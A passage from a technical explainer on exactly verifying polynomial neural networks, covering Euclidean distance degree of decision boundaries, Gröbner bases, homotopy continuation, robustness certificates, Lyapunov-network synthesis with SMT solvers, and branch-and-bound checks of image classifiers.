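Distance here means straight-line distance. Limiting the change in each input separately, which defines a box, leads to different equations. Alexandr and colleagues leave other distances to future work.

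### Why the remaining classes don't matter

Suppose the network predicts class c at the input ξ, and we want the nearest point where c ties with another class c′. The two classes tie where f_c′ − f_c = 0. Such a point is on the decision boundary only if no other class scores higher there, which adds an inequality f_i ≤ f_c for every remaining class i. With n inputs and k classes, the conditions for a nearest point then include n + k − 1 polynomial equations in as many unknowns, as well as the inequalities.

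Alexandr and colleagues prove that we can drop the inequalities. Take a classifier with one input x and the three scores 4, x² and 4x². At x = 0 the first class wins. The first two scores are equal at x = 2, but this point is not on the decision boundary because the third score is 16 there. Dropping the inequalities makes x = 2 a candidate, but this does not change the distance we find, because the first and third scores are equal at x = 1, which is closer.

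The general argument is the same. Let p be the nearest point to ξ where class c ties with any other class. Class c has the strictly highest score at ξ. If another class matched its score on the line segment from ξ to p before reaching p, that would be a nearer tie, contradicting the choice of p. So c scores strictly higher than every other class until p, and by continuity no class scores higher than c at p. The tie at p is therefore for first place. The proof requires only continuous scores and a unique highest-scoring class at ξ, so it also covers ReLU networks.

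### The equations for the nearest point

Write B for f_c − f_c′. At the nearest point x of a smooth boundary, the line from ξ meets the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise we could slide along the boundary and get closer. The vector x − ξ is therefore a multiple of the gradient of B:

x − ξ + λ∇B(x) = 0
B(x) = 0.

This applies the critical-point method to distance. Each competing class has its own system of n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns, which are the n inputs and λ. With 8 inputs and 10 classes, each system has 9 equations instead of 17.

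For the running example at ξ = (3, 1), the equations are

x₁ − 3 + 4λx₂ = 0
x₂ − 1 + 4λx₁ = 0
4x₁x₂ = 0.

They have two solutions, (3, 0) at distance 1 and (0, 1) at distance 3.

### Euclidean distance degree

These systems usually also have non-real solutions. The Euclidean distance degree (ED degree) of a boundary is the number of complex critical points of the distance from a generic input. A generic input is one outside an exceptional set of zero volume, so a random input is generic with probability one. A straight line has ED degree 1. A circle has ED degree 2 because its nearest and farthest points are both critical. Most ellipses have ED degree 4.

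For one hidden layer of h units with activation t^d and generic weights, Alexandr and colleagues prove that

The Euclidean distance (ED) degree of the decision boundary is d · (1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)), where m = min(n, h).

The smaller of the two widths matters because h hidden units depend on at most h directions in the input space. If there are more inputs than hidden units, moving in the other directions doesn't change the network's output, so the shortest path to the boundary never includes such a move.

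The formula gives an ED degree of 2m for quadratic activations and 3(2^m − 1) for cubic ones. With 100 inputs and at least 100 hidden units, the ED degree is 200 for a quadratic network and about 3.8 × 10³⁰ for a cubic one.

In deeper networks the widths of the later layers matter too. Let D = d^s be the total degree with s hidden layers. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, the ED degree is the largest possible for a boundary of that degree:

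D · (1 + (D − 1) + … + (D − 1)^(n−1)).

For the earlier network with ten inputs and five hidden layers of ten squaring units, this is about 874 trillion.

If the first layer is at least as wide as the input and all the later ones have a single unit, the formula becomes

D · (1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)^(n−1)).

Here the first layer computes a polynomial P(x), and the later layers only apply a one-variable polynomial to it. The boundary therefore consists of d^(s−1) surfaces of the form P(x) = constant, each with the same ED degree as the boundary of a shallow network. For a network with two inputs, squaring units, and hidden layers of widths 2, 1 and 1, the ED degree is 16, compared with 64 for a generic curve of the same degree.

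No general formula is known for widths in between, so Alexandr and colleagues computed examples. The table lists some of them beside the values of the two formulas.

| Inputs | Hidden widths | Activation | Total degree | Later layers of width 1 | Computed ED degree | All layers wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | t² | 4 | 12 | 36 | 52 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | t² | 4 | 16 | 64 | 160 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | t² | 8 | 24 | 328 | 456 |
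| 3 | 3, 2 | t³ | 9 | 63 | 333 | 657 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | t³ | 9 | does not apply | 81 | 657 |

The last two rows have the same widths in a different order, but the ED degree is only a quarter as large when the narrow layer comes first. In that case the whole network depends on only two directions in the input space, and its ED degree is 81, the value for a generic plane curve of degree 9. Putting the narrowest layer first therefore makes a network easier to verify.

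### Computing the ED degree with Gröbner bases

The symbolic algorithm removes λ by stating the right-angle condition differently. Two vectors are parallel exactly when all the 2 × 2 determinants formed from their entries are zero. These determinants are called minors. With two inputs there is only one, and the condition is

(ξ₁ − x₁) · ∂B/∂x₂ − (ξ₂ − x₂) · ∂B/∂x₁ = 0.

For the running example at (3, 1), dividing by 4 gives

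x₁(3 − x₁) − x₂(1 − x₂) = 0.

Together with x₁x₂ = 0, this has the solutions (3, 0) and (0, 1) from before, and also (0, 0). The two lines of the boundary cross at the origin, and both partial derivatives of B are zero there, so the minor is zero there for every ξ. Boundary points where all partial derivatives of B are zero are called singular.

Saturation enlarges the ideal to remove the solutions where the gradient is zero. To saturate by a single polynomial p, we can reuse the Rabinowitsch trick. We add the equation 1 − tp = 0, which rules out p = 0, and then eliminate t. In the running example, saturation leaves two solutions.

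The ED degree is the number of monomials not divisible by any leading term of the resulting Gröbner basis. Every step uses only rational arithmetic. Alexandr and colleagues run the algorithm at a randomly chosen input because the ED degree describes the boundary rather than a particular test point.

### A worked example

One of their examples has two inputs, two squaring units and two classes. The hidden units are

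z₁ = (x₁ + 2x₂)²
z₂ = (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)²

and the scores are 2z₁ + z₂ + 2 and z₁ + 2z₂ + 1. Subtracting the second score from the first gives

B = z₁ − z₂ + 1 = −8x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂² − 6x₁ − 2x₂.

The boundary B = 0 is a hyperbola with ED degree 4, as the formula predicts.

At the test input (−2, 0) the scores are 35 and 55, so the network predicts the second class. The right-angle condition, divided by 2, is

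x₁² − 11x₁x₂ − x₂² + 3x₁ − 9x₂ + 2 = 0.

Eliminating x₁ from this and B = 0 leaves

(5x₂ − 2)²(25x₂² + 4x₂ − 2) = 0.

All the roots are real, and each determines one value of x₁:

| Critical point | Multiplicity | Distance from (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.832, −0.374) | 1 | 1.226 |
| (−0.8, 0.4) | 2 | 1.265 |
| (−0.048, 0.214) | 1 | 1.964 |

The robustness radius is therefore about 1.226. A radius of 1.2 is certified, but 1.25 is not, because the input (−0.82, −0.38) is 1.24 away from the test input and the network assigns it to the first class, with scores of about 10.38 and 10.27.

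For a single layer of squaring units there is also a shortcut. The boundary has the form xᵀAx + bᵀx + c = 0 with a symmetric matrix A, and the right-angle condition becomes

(I + 2λA)x = ξ − λb.

For a fixed λ this is a linear system, so we can solve for x and substitute the result into B = 0. Clearing denominators leaves a polynomial in λ alone. In the example it is, up to a constant factor,

(5λ + 1)²(20λ² − 4λ − 1) = 0.

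Every shallow quadratic network reduces to one unknown in this way, so verifying one does not require a general Gröbner basis computation.

### Inputs where critical points merge

The test input (−2, 0) is not generic, because two of its four critical points coincide. The ED discriminant is the set of inputs where this happens. Alexandr and colleagues compute it by treating the coordinates of the test input as unknowns u₁ and u₂, adding the condition that the system has a repeated solution, and eliminating every other variable. For the example, this gives a single polynomial of degree 6.

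Crossing the discriminant changes the number of real critical points. The input (−2.1, 0) has four. At (−2, 0) the middle two merge into one, and at (−1.9, 0) they become a pair of non-real solutions, leaving two real ones. There are four complex solutions on both sides, so finding all of them takes about the same work.

Usually only a minority of the critical points are real. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, one input and random weights, the expected number of real critical points is d/√(2d − 1) out of d, or about 1.3 out of 3 when d = 3. With n inputs, the expected number of real critical points grows no faster than d^(n/2), while the number of complex ones grows like d^n. Trained weights are not random, so these averages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that most of the computation goes into solutions that the verifier then discards.

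### Weights that make the boundary simpler

The ED degree is also lower for some special weights, and the set of these weights is the parameter discriminant. For shallow quadratic networks, Alexandr and colleagues describe it completely. Let r be the number of different nonzero eigenvalues of A, and let M be the matrix obtained by bordering A with b/2 and c. The ED degree is then

The value is 2r if rank M = rank A + 1, 2r + 1 if rank M = rank A + 2, and 2r − 2 if rank M = rank A.

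With two inputs, ellipses and hyperbolas have ED degree 4, parabolas have 3, and circles have 2. Two crossing lines also have 2, including the perpendicular axes of the running example. In the worked example, the boundary is a pair of crossing lines whenever the two output biases are equal, because B is then z₁ − z₂, a difference of two squares, which factors.

They suggest using this during training, such as by adding a penalty that pushes the boundary towards a circle. It is doubtful that this would help much, because the ED degree drops only when the relevant polynomial in the weights is exactly zero, and a penalty normally makes it small but not zero. An almost circular ellipse still has ED degree 4, and some of its critical points may be harder to compute accurately. Training would have to impose the structure exactly, as a narrow first layer does.

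### Homotopy continuation

To certify trained networks, Alexandr and colleagues use a numerical method. Homotopy continuation starts from an easy system G with known solutions and deforms it gradually into the target system F, following each solution as it moves. The combined system is

H = γ(1 − t)G + tF,

which is a multiple of G at t = 0 and equal to F at t = 1. For example, we can start from x³ − 1 = 0, whose solutions are the three cube roots of 1, and arrive at the solutions of x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0, which are 2 and 1 ± √3i.

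The number γ is a random complex constant that keeps the paths apart. Suppose we deform x² − 1 into x² + 1 with γ = 1. Then H = x² − 1 + 2t, and the two solutions collide at 0 when t = 1/2, so a program cannot match the solutions after the collision to those before it. If γ is not a real number, no collision happens before t = 1. For general systems, a random γ avoids collisions with probability one.

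The program follows each path in small steps. It predicts the next point by moving along the tangent, then corrects the prediction with a few rounds of Newton's method. If the correction fails to converge, it tries a shorter step. At t = 1 it keeps the solutions whose imaginary parts are below a tolerance and reports the smallest distance from the input to any of them. In theory, following all the paths finds every isolated complex solution, which is why Alexandr and colleagues describe the certification as exact.

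### Results on trained networks

They tested the certifier on 160 instances, using two-class networks with 8 inputs, one hidden layer of 6 or 10 units, and activation t² or t³. The radius ε was 0.2 or 0.5. In some instances they planted a counterexample by choosing a point at a distance between 0.98ε and ε from the input and training the network to misclassify it. The other instances, called clean, had no planted counterexample, but the network could still be non-robust.

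| Hidden units | Activation | ED degree | Seconds per instance (ε = 0.2 / 0.5) | Clean instances found not robust (ε = 0.2 / 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | t² | 12 | 0.045 / 0.055 | 60% / 60% |
| 10 | t² | 16 | 0.033 / 0.034 | 30% / 50% |
| 6 | t³ | 189 | 5.80 / 5.44 | 20% / 40% |
| 10 | t³ | 765 | 4.61 / 4.46 | 30% / 50% |

The certifier reported every instance with a planted counterexample as not robust. The planted points are so close to the edge of the ball that random sampling or a local search could easily miss them. But this test only checks whether the certifier wrongly reports those instances as robust. The benchmark doesn't independently confirm that the clean instances reported as robust really are.

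The ED degree explains the large gap in running time between quadratic and cubic networks, but it doesn't explain every difference. Cubic networks with ED degree 765 took less time than those with ED degree 189, probably because the work depends on how many paths the program starts, which can exceed the number of solutions it finds. The start system contains the same monomials as the target system, and the expanded boundary polynomial has the same monomials for both widths, so the narrower network would also need at least 765 paths. Most of them would lead to no valid critical point, and paths that run off to infinity often take longer to follow.

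### Attention without softmax

Alexandr and colleagues also study lightning self-attention, a simplified form of the attention mechanism in transformers that leaves out the softmax function. Softmax is not a polynomial, and without it each output is a cubic polynomial in the inputs. The decision boundaries in their experiments had strictly smaller ED degrees than generic cubic boundaries with the same number n of inputs, which have ED degree 3(2ⁿ − 1). Symbolic elimination was infeasible for these modules, so the evidence is numerical.

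Some reduction is expected if there are no biases, because every term of the boundary polynomial then has degree exactly 3 and the boundary consists of lines through the origin. Even a generic boundary of this kind has an ED degree of only 3(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1), slightly less than half the usual value.

### How exact is "exact"?

The method is exact in that it solves the original problem, not a relaxed version of it. The computation uses floating-point arithmetic, and there are three ways it could return a radius that is too large.

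The tolerance for treating a solution as real affects the reported radius. Accepting a non-real solution by mistake can only make the radius smaller, which is safe, but rejecting a real one can make it larger. Rounding matters most near the ED discriminant, where an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the equations can move a double solution by about 10⁻⁸ and give it an imaginary part. In the worked example this would not affect the radius, because the double solution is not the nearest point.

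The program could also miss a solution when two paths pass close to each other, because a step that is too long can jump from one path to the other, and the program then finds the same solution twice. If the missed solution is the nearest point, the certificate is wrong.

The remaining problem would exist even with perfect arithmetic. As with the badly described circle earlier, the equations can miss points where the gradient is zero. Take the boundary

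B = x₂³ − x₁² = 0,

which a network with three cubic units can produce, since x₁² = ((x₁ + 1)³ − (x₁ − 1)³ − 2)/6. The boundary has a sharp tip at the origin, and this is the nearest boundary point to the input (0, −1). But the gradient is zero at the tip, and the equations for the nearest point have no real solution at all. A program that relied on them would conclude that the network is robust at every radius, although the class changes just over one unit away.

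Networks with generic weights have smooth boundaries, so training will almost never produce this situation exactly. A complete verifier must still cover every network, and can do so by also solving the system in which B and all its partial derivatives are zero.

### Certifying numerical solutions

Interval arithmetic can prove that an exact solution lies near an approximate one. Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020), in *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*, added this method to HomotopyContinuation.jl, which the certifier uses. They note that numerical solvers routinely handle systems with thousands of solutions, but that an earlier certification program relied on computationally intensive rational arithmetic.

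Their implementation uses Krawczyk's method. For one equation f(x) = 0 and an interval I with midpoint m, it computes

K = m − f(m)/f′(m) + (1 − f′(I)/f′(m)) · (I − m),

where f′(I) is an interval that contains every value of f′ on I. If K lies inside I, then I contains exactly one solution. Take the factor 25x₂² + 4x₂ − 2 from the worked example and the interval from −0.38 to −0.37. The midpoint is −0.375, and the first two terms of K give −0.37394. On I the slope varies only between −15 and −14.5, so the last term is at most 0.00009 in size. K is therefore well inside I, and we have proved that there is one solution near −0.374.

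For several unknowns, the test uses matrices instead of slopes and boxes instead of intervals. It can also prove that a solution is real without using a tolerance. If a small complex box contains exactly one solution of a system with real coefficients, and also contains the conjugate of that solution, the two must be equal.

The test works only for nonsingular solutions, where the matrix of partial derivatives is invertible, so it cannot certify the double solution (−0.8, 0.4). It proves that the solutions found are genuine, but by itself it doesn't prove that there are no others.

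Counting the solutions can prove that none are missing, because the number of nonsingular solutions cannot exceed the generic number for that type of network. If the program certifies 765 different solutions for one of the cubic networks with 10 hidden units, it has found them all. If it certifies fewer, either the weights or the input are special or the program has lost a path, and telling which takes further work. At the test input (−2, 0), it could certify only two of the four solutions. A Gröbner basis could settle such cases because it gives the exact number of solutions, counted with multiplicity.

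Another way is to certify each path by enclosing it in a chain of boxes, so that the program cannot jump to a neighbouring path. *Certified homotopy tracking using the Krawczyk method* (2024) develops this approach, and *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking* (2025) studies what can be guaranteed about it in advance. The start system must still have enough paths to reach every solution, and certified tracking needs more computation than ordinary tracking.

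### Gröbner bases from start to finish

For small networks we can avoid floating-point arithmetic altogether. In the worked example, let q be the squared distance from the test input, so that q = (x₁ + 2)² + x₂². Adding this equation to the system and eliminating everything except q gives

(5q − 8)(25q² − 134q + 145) = 0.

Sturm's method shows that no root lies between 0 and 1.44, so no critical point lies within 1.2 of the input. Because the boundary is smooth, this proves that the radius 1.2 is safe. The proof uses only rational numbers and doesn't depend on which solutions are real.

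Alexandr and colleagues use symbolic elimination to compute ED degrees and discriminants, but their benchmark results come from homotopy continuation. A published verifier that uses Gröbner bases from start to finish on trained neural networks is hard to find, although one may exist. Most comparable work concerns digital circuits. Kaufmann and Berthomieu cite algebraic methods for multipliers, dividers and finite-field circuits.

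Experience with circuits suggests that general-purpose software would not be enough for networks either. *New developments in the theory of Groebner bases* (2008) reports successful verification at the level of individual bits, using new algorithms and data structures designed for polynomials in 0/1 variables. Existing general implementations could not solve the same problems. The paper also warns that many models have too many unknowns for a Gröbner basis computation, and that it is unrealistic to expect the method to match specialised commercial tools for circuits.

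## Small networks that certify the stability of a dynamical system

Control engineers can train a network with only two or three inputs to serve as a proof that a machine or physical process settles down by itself. Polynomial activations suit this purpose because they let a solver check the proof exactly.

### Lyapunov functions

A dynamical system is a rule for how a list of numbers, called the state, changes over time. The example in this section is

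x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂
x₂′ = −x₂,

where a prime means the rate of change. Both rates are 0 at the origin, so a system that starts there stays there, and the origin is called an equilibrium. It is asymptotically stable if the system stays close when it starts close enough, and then returns to it.

Most systems have no explicit solution, so engineers look for a Lyapunov function instead. This is a function V of the state that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. It is 0 at the equilibrium, and at every other state in the region of interest it satisfies

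V > 0
V′ = (∂V/∂x₁)·x₁′ + (∂V/∂x₂)·x₂′ < 0.

The second condition means that V decreases along every trajectory. If V is a polynomial network and the system's equations are polynomials, then V′ is also a polynomial. Both conditions are therefore polynomial inequalities, and a counterexample is a state other than the equilibrium where V ≤ 0 or V′ ≥ 0. If the network has no biases and its activation is 0 at 0, then V is automatically 0 at the origin.

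### A check by hand

The smallest candidate has one squaring unit, V = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)². It always fails because it is 0 at the state (w₂, −w₁). The first layer needs at least as many units as there are state variables. With fewer, the state can move away from the origin in some direction without changing any unit, so V stays at 0. This rules out the narrow first layers that made decision boundaries easier to analyse.

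Two units are enough. With V = x₁² + x₂², the first condition is obvious, and the second becomes

V′ = 2x₁(−x₁ + x₁x₂) + 2x₂(−x₂) = −2p, where p = x₁² − x₁²x₂ + x₂².

So p must be positive away from the origin. On the disc of radius 2 it is, because

p = (x₂ − x₁²/2)² + x₁²x₂²/4 + x₁²(4 − x₁² − x₂²)/4.

No term on the right is negative on the disc, and the two squares are both 0 only at the origin. This is a Positivstellensatz certificate.

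The same candidate fails on the disc of radius 3 because p = 4 − 8 + 4 = 0 at the state (2, 2), so V is not decreasing there. Where p = 0, apart from the origin, x₁² = x₂²/(x₂ − 1), so the squared distance from the origin is x₂³/(x₂ − 1). The smallest value of this is 27/4, at x₂ = 3/2, so the candidate works on every disc of radius less than √(27/4), or about 2.598.

Changing a weight extends the result to a disc of any radius R. By the same argument, the network V = x₁² + (Rx₂/2)² satisfies both conditions on that disc.

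### Training against counterexamples

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, automated the search for such weights. Their program alternates between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner picks random states and trains the network by gradient descent until both conditions hold at all of them.
2. The verifier fixes the weights and asks the SMT solver Z3 two separate questions, whether any state in the region has V ≤ 0 and whether any has V′ ≥ 0.
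3. If Z3 finds such a state, the program adds it to the learner's list, together with 20 random states nearby, and training resumes. If both answers are no, the network is a Lyapunov function on the whole region.

This is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The program includes the nearby states because the learner otherwise tends to fix one counterexample at a time, and the next one is right beside it. For the example system on a disc of radius 100, using a network with two squaring units, the program found two counterexamples and succeeded in the third round.

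The method is complete only for a given network. Z3 can in principle decide whether a candidate works, but the loop may keep producing candidates that don't work forever, and a failed search proves nothing about the system. Abate and colleagues stopped after 100 rounds and allowed 30 seconds for verification. The table shows their total running times in seconds for the example system, using networks with only squaring units.

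| Radius | 2 units | 10 units | 50 units | 200 units | Layers of 10 and 5 | Layers of 100 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.63 | 11.41 | 2.28 | 9.74 |
| 100 | 3.68 | 3.03 | 11.46 | 119.40 | 222.12 | timed out |
| 500 | timed out | 72.09 | 12.01 | 371.65 | timed out | timed out |

The network x₁² + (250x₂)² has two units and works at radius 500, so a solution existed and the program failed to find it. Abate and colleagues suggest that a network with few units may not be flexible enough for a large region, but that can't be the reason for this system. Adding units to a single layer doesn't widen the choice of V. At any width, V is a quadratic expression with three coefficients, and if it is positive away from the origin, it is a sum of two squares, which two units can represent. Any benefit from the extra units must therefore have come from easier training.

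For the same reason, verifying the 200-unit network is less impressive than it sounds. Z3's queries contain only the two state variables, and once the solver has multiplied everything out, the weights combine into just those three coefficients. With two hidden layers, V has degree 4 and five coefficients, again at any width.

The number of state variables matters more. Abate and colleagues also compared their program with other methods on four systems, restricted to states with no negative coordinates. One of these methods was SOSTOOLS, which searches numerically for sums of squares. Because its answers are approximate, they used Z3 to find where those answers were valid.

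| System | Radius reached | Total seconds | Seconds spent on verification | Radius reached by SOSTOOLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y | 500 | 12.01 | 1.28 | 800 |
| x′ = −x + 2x²y, y′ = −y | 100 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 25 |
| x′ = −x, y′ = −2y + 0.1xy² + z, z′ = −z − 1.5y | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.29 | timed out |
| x′ = −3x − 0.1xy³, y′ = −y + z, z′ = −z | 1,000 | 33.27 | 33.11 | timed out |

Training took most of the total time for systems with two variables, but verification took over 90% of it for systems with three. Abate and colleagues list their verifier's sensitivity to the number of variables as a limitation.

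An earlier program for training Lyapunov networks, Neural Lyapunov Control, reached only radius 1 on these systems and had to leave out a ball of radius 0.1 around the equilibrium. Its solver tolerates small numerical errors, and however small the tolerance, these can produce false counterexamples near the equilibrium, where V and V′ are both close to 0. Z3 avoids these false counterexamples by using exact arithmetic. Leaving out the ball weakens the result, since the system might settle near the equilibrium without converging to it.

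### What the certificate covers

A trajectory that starts in a disc can leave it, so a Lyapunov function on the disc doesn't prove that every such trajectory converges. In the example system, V = x₁² + (50x₂)² satisfies both conditions on the disc of radius 100. But a trajectory that starts at (50, 50), well inside the disc, reaches x₁ = e⁴⁹, or about 2 × 10²¹, before it comes back.

V does guarantee that a trajectory cannot leave a region of the form V ≤ c if that region lies inside the disc. The largest such region is an ellipse that extends 100 units from the origin along the x₁ axis but only 2 along the x₂ axis. For V = x₁² + x₂² on the disc of radius 2, these regions are discs, and every trajectory that starts in the disc converges.

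Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, build this distinction into their definitions. To prove convergence from a given set of starting states, their program requires the set to lie inside a region V ≤ c on which both Lyapunov conditions hold. The framework also covers other properties, such as reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe region, and it can train a controller network together with the network that certifies the system. The activations don't have to be polynomial, since Edwards and colleagues list Z3 for polynomial functions and other solvers, such as dReal, for functions like tanh.

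To prove that a system never enters an unsafe region, the framework uses a barrier certificate. This is a function B that is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, with B′ < 0 wherever B = 0. A trajectory would have to cross the surface B = 0 to become unsafe, but it can't because B is decreasing there.

### How an SMT solver decides such questions

Few SMT solvers could replace Z3 in this role. *Satisfiability Checking meets Symbolic Computation (Project Paper)* (2016) names only two that were then complete for polynomial constraints over the real numbers, Z3 and SMT-RAT. Jovanović and de Moura introduced Z3's method, the search by trial values mentioned earlier, in *Solving Non-Linear Arithmetic* (2012).

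Take the candidate V = x₁² + x₂² on the disc of radius 3. The solver looks for a state with

x₁² + x₂² ≤ 9
x₁² − x₁²x₂ + x₂² ≤ 0
x₁ ≠ 0 or x₂ ≠ 0.

Suppose the solver first tries x₁ = 1. The second constraint becomes x₂² − x₂ + 1 ≤ 0, which no real x₂ satisfies. Testing values of x₁ one at a time would never end, so the solver works out how far the same conflict extends. It does this with the projection step of cylindrical algebraic decomposition, applied only to the polynomials involved in the conflict. Here the only one is a quadratic in x₂ with discriminant x₁⁴ − 4x₁². The discriminant is zero only at −2, 0 and 2, so the conflict is the same for every x₁ between 0 and 2. The solver records a new constraint that excludes this interval.

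The value x₁ = −1 excludes the interval from −2 to 0 in the same way. With x₁ = 0, the second constraint forces x₂ = 0, but the third excludes the origin. With x₁ = 2, the second constraint becomes (x₂ − 2)² ≤ 0, so x₂ = 2. The first constraint also holds because 8 ≤ 9, and the solver returns the counterexample (2, 2).

On the disc of radius 2, the first constraint forces x₂ = 0 when x₁ = 2, while the second still forces x₂ = 2. The constraints also contradict each other at x₁ = −2, and the disc contains no states with |x₁| > 2. No value of x₁ is therefore possible, which proves the property.

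A value may also be irrational. The solver stores such a number exactly, as a polynomial together with an interval that contains just one of its roots.

When constraints contain alternatives, like the "or" above, the solver also has to choose which one to satisfy. It does this as a SAT solver does, by guessing, working out the consequences, and recording a new clause when a guess fails. The search could run forever if new constraints kept appearing, but Jovanović and de Moura prove that it always stops if the constraints the solver can learn all come from some finite set. Repeatedly projecting the original polynomials provides such a set.

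Wang improves the handling of alternatives by computing which values satisfy a whole clause before choosing a part of it. This would probably help little with Lyapunov questions, which contain almost no alternatives. Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues (2020) designed a variant that suits these questions better because it is meant for lists of constraints that must all hold. It also tries partial solutions and learns from conflicts, and it stops when it finds a solution or when the failed attempts together rule out every value.

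### Finding contradictions in a Gröbner basis

Nothing in this search requires a Gröbner basis. Tiwari (2005), in *An Algebraic Approach for the Unsatisfiability of Nonlinear Constraints*, proposed a method built around one. Tiwari's slides *Theory of Reals for Verification and Synthesis of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* illustrate it with the constraints x³ = x and x > 2. Write v for x − 2, so that v must be positive, and rank v below x. The Gröbner basis then contains

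v³ + 6v² + 11v + 6 = 0.

Every term on the left is positive, so the constraints contradict each other. The sign condition on v stays outside the algebra, unlike that of a slack variable that enters as a square. The program searches the basis for a polynomial that this condition makes positive.

Such a polynomial may exist in the ideal without appearing in the basis. Tiwari gives the equations

v₁ + v₂ − 1 = 0
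v₂v₃ − v₂ + 2 = 0

with all three variables positive. They are already a Gröbner basis, and neither shows a contradiction. But if we give the product v₂v₃ a name of its own, v₄, and rank it low, the basis contains v₁ + v₄ + 1 = 0, which is impossible. The Positivstellensatz guarantees that some choice of new names always works when the constraints have no solution. Finding it is a matter of heuristics, which may never terminate, as Platzer and colleagues point out. For the Lyapunov candidate on the disc of radius 2, the program would have to think of naming the square (x₂ − x₁²/2)².

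### How much Gröbner bases help in practice

In the comparison on 97 problems described earlier, Platzer and colleagues ran two programs that translated inequalities into equations and used Gröbner bases alone. These solved 34 and 33 problems within ten minutes each. A third program, which combined Gröbner bases with Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a standard method for linear inequalities, solved 50. Combining Gröbner bases with sums of squares solved 75, and Mathematica solved 96.

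Both programs that used Gröbner bases alone solved all 21 problems about loops in textbook algorithms, where the properties are mostly equations. They solved only 3 of the 21 problems in the main group on train control, which depends on inequalities between speeds and distances.

In *On Gröbner Bases in the Context of Satisfiability-Modulo-Theories Solving*, Junges, Loup and colleagues measured what a Gröbner basis adds to a solver that already has other methods. They wrote a module for SMT-RAT that runs after the solver for linear constraints and before the slower solvers for nonlinear constraints. The module computes a basis of the equations and reports a conflict if the basis contains 1. Otherwise, it divides each inequality by the basis. If the remainder is a constant, the inequality is either always true, and the module can drop it, or always false, and the module reports a conflict.

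An SMT solver constantly adds and removes constraints. When the solver adds an equation, the module extends its existing basis. It keeps earlier bases on a stack so that it can restore them when the solver removes constraints. The module also records which original constraints each polynomial came from, so that when it finds a conflict, it can identify the constraints responsible. The solver then avoids that combination in future.

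Junges and colleagues tried six settings on three collections of problems. For three of the settings, the table shows how many problems were solved faster and how many slower than without the module. The last column is for a hypothetical solver that always picks the best of the six settings.

| Problems | Smallest difference counted | Original constraints passed on | Simplified constraints passed on, with variables eliminated | Inequalities turned into equations | Best setting each time |
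|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 421 from KeYmaera | 5 ms | 102 faster, 36 slower | 119 faster, 51 slower | 183 faster, 45 slower | 252 faster, 4 slower |
| 8,276 from MetiTarski | 25 ms | 267 faster, 231 slower | 254 faster, 613 slower | 167 faster, 1,410 slower | 698 faster, 77 slower |
| 180 called Bounce | 500 ms | none | 77 faster, 7 slower | none | 78 faster, none slower |

The module made little difference to most problems but a large difference to a few. No setting was best on all three collections, and turning inequalities into equations worked well on the first but badly on the second. According to the current documentation of SMT-RAT's *GBModule*, later solvers may not perform better on the simplified constraints.

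For Lyapunov networks, the benefit is probably smaller still. After substitution, the problems given to the solver contain only inequalities, so there are no equations to compute a basis from. Keeping one equation per neuron doesn't help, because dividing by those equations performs the same substitution.

Barrier certificates are more promising, because one of their conditions applies only where B = 0. Tiwari's slides include the system

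x₁′ = −x₁ − x₂
x₂′ = x₁ − x₂

and the claim that a trajectory starting in the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1/2 never leaves it. Two squaring units and an output bias give B = x₁² + x₂² − 1/2, and then

B′ = 2x₁(−x₁ − x₂) + 2x₂(x₁ − x₂) = −2x₁² − 2x₂².

Dividing B′ by B leaves the remainder −1. A counterexample would need B′ ≥ 0, which reduces to −1 ≥ 0, so the module would report the conflict before any slower method was needed.

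## Polynomial image classifiers checked by branch and bound

The trained polynomial networks in the last two sections had at most eight inputs. A classifier needs 784 inputs for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. A polynomial of degree 4 in 3,072 variables can have about 3.7 trillion terms, so expanding it and computing a Gröbner basis from the result are both infeasible. In *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) verified classifiers of this size with branch and bound, a numerical method that never expands the polynomial.

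### Networks built from products

Their networks have no activation function. The degree comes from multiplying layers together entry by entry. For an input vector x, the layers are

h₁ = W₁x
hₙ = (Wₙx) ⊙ hₙ₋₁ + hₙ₋₁ for n = 2, …, N,

and the class scores are Ch_N + β. Every layer sees the original input again through its own weight matrix Wₙ. Unrolling the recursion shows that each entry of h_N is a product of N linear expressions:

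(w₁·x)(1 + w₂·x)(1 + w₃·x)…(1 + w_N·x).

The scores therefore have degree at most N. Each extra layer adds 1 to the degree, whereas a layer of squaring units doubles it. The number of weights also grows in proportion to N. With 3,072 inputs, 25 hidden units and degree 4, the matrices W₁ to W₄ contain 307,200 weights.

The running example fits this form with N = 2 and two hidden units. One unit computes 4x₁(1 + x₂). The other has zero weights in its second layer and computes 4x₁, so their difference is 4x₁x₂. Designers can also replace the matrices with convolutions. They can also feed the output of one such network into another, which multiplies the networks' degrees.

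### Splitting the input box

The property is local robustness on a box. Each pixel may change by at most ε, and pixel values stay between 0 and 1. For the correct class t and a competing class c, let g be the score of t minus the score of c. The classifier is robust if the minimum of g over the box is positive for every competitor. The program starts with the highest-scoring competitor and proceeds as follows:

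1. Put the whole box on a list.
2. Take the box with the lowest lower bound for g from the list, and cut it in half across its widest side.
3. In each half, search for a point where g is small by moving downhill in short steps. If the search finds g ≤ 0, stop and report a counterexample.
4. Compute a lower bound for g on each half. If the bound is positive, discard that half, and otherwise add it to the list.
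5. If the list is empty, g is positive on the whole box. Otherwise return to step 2.

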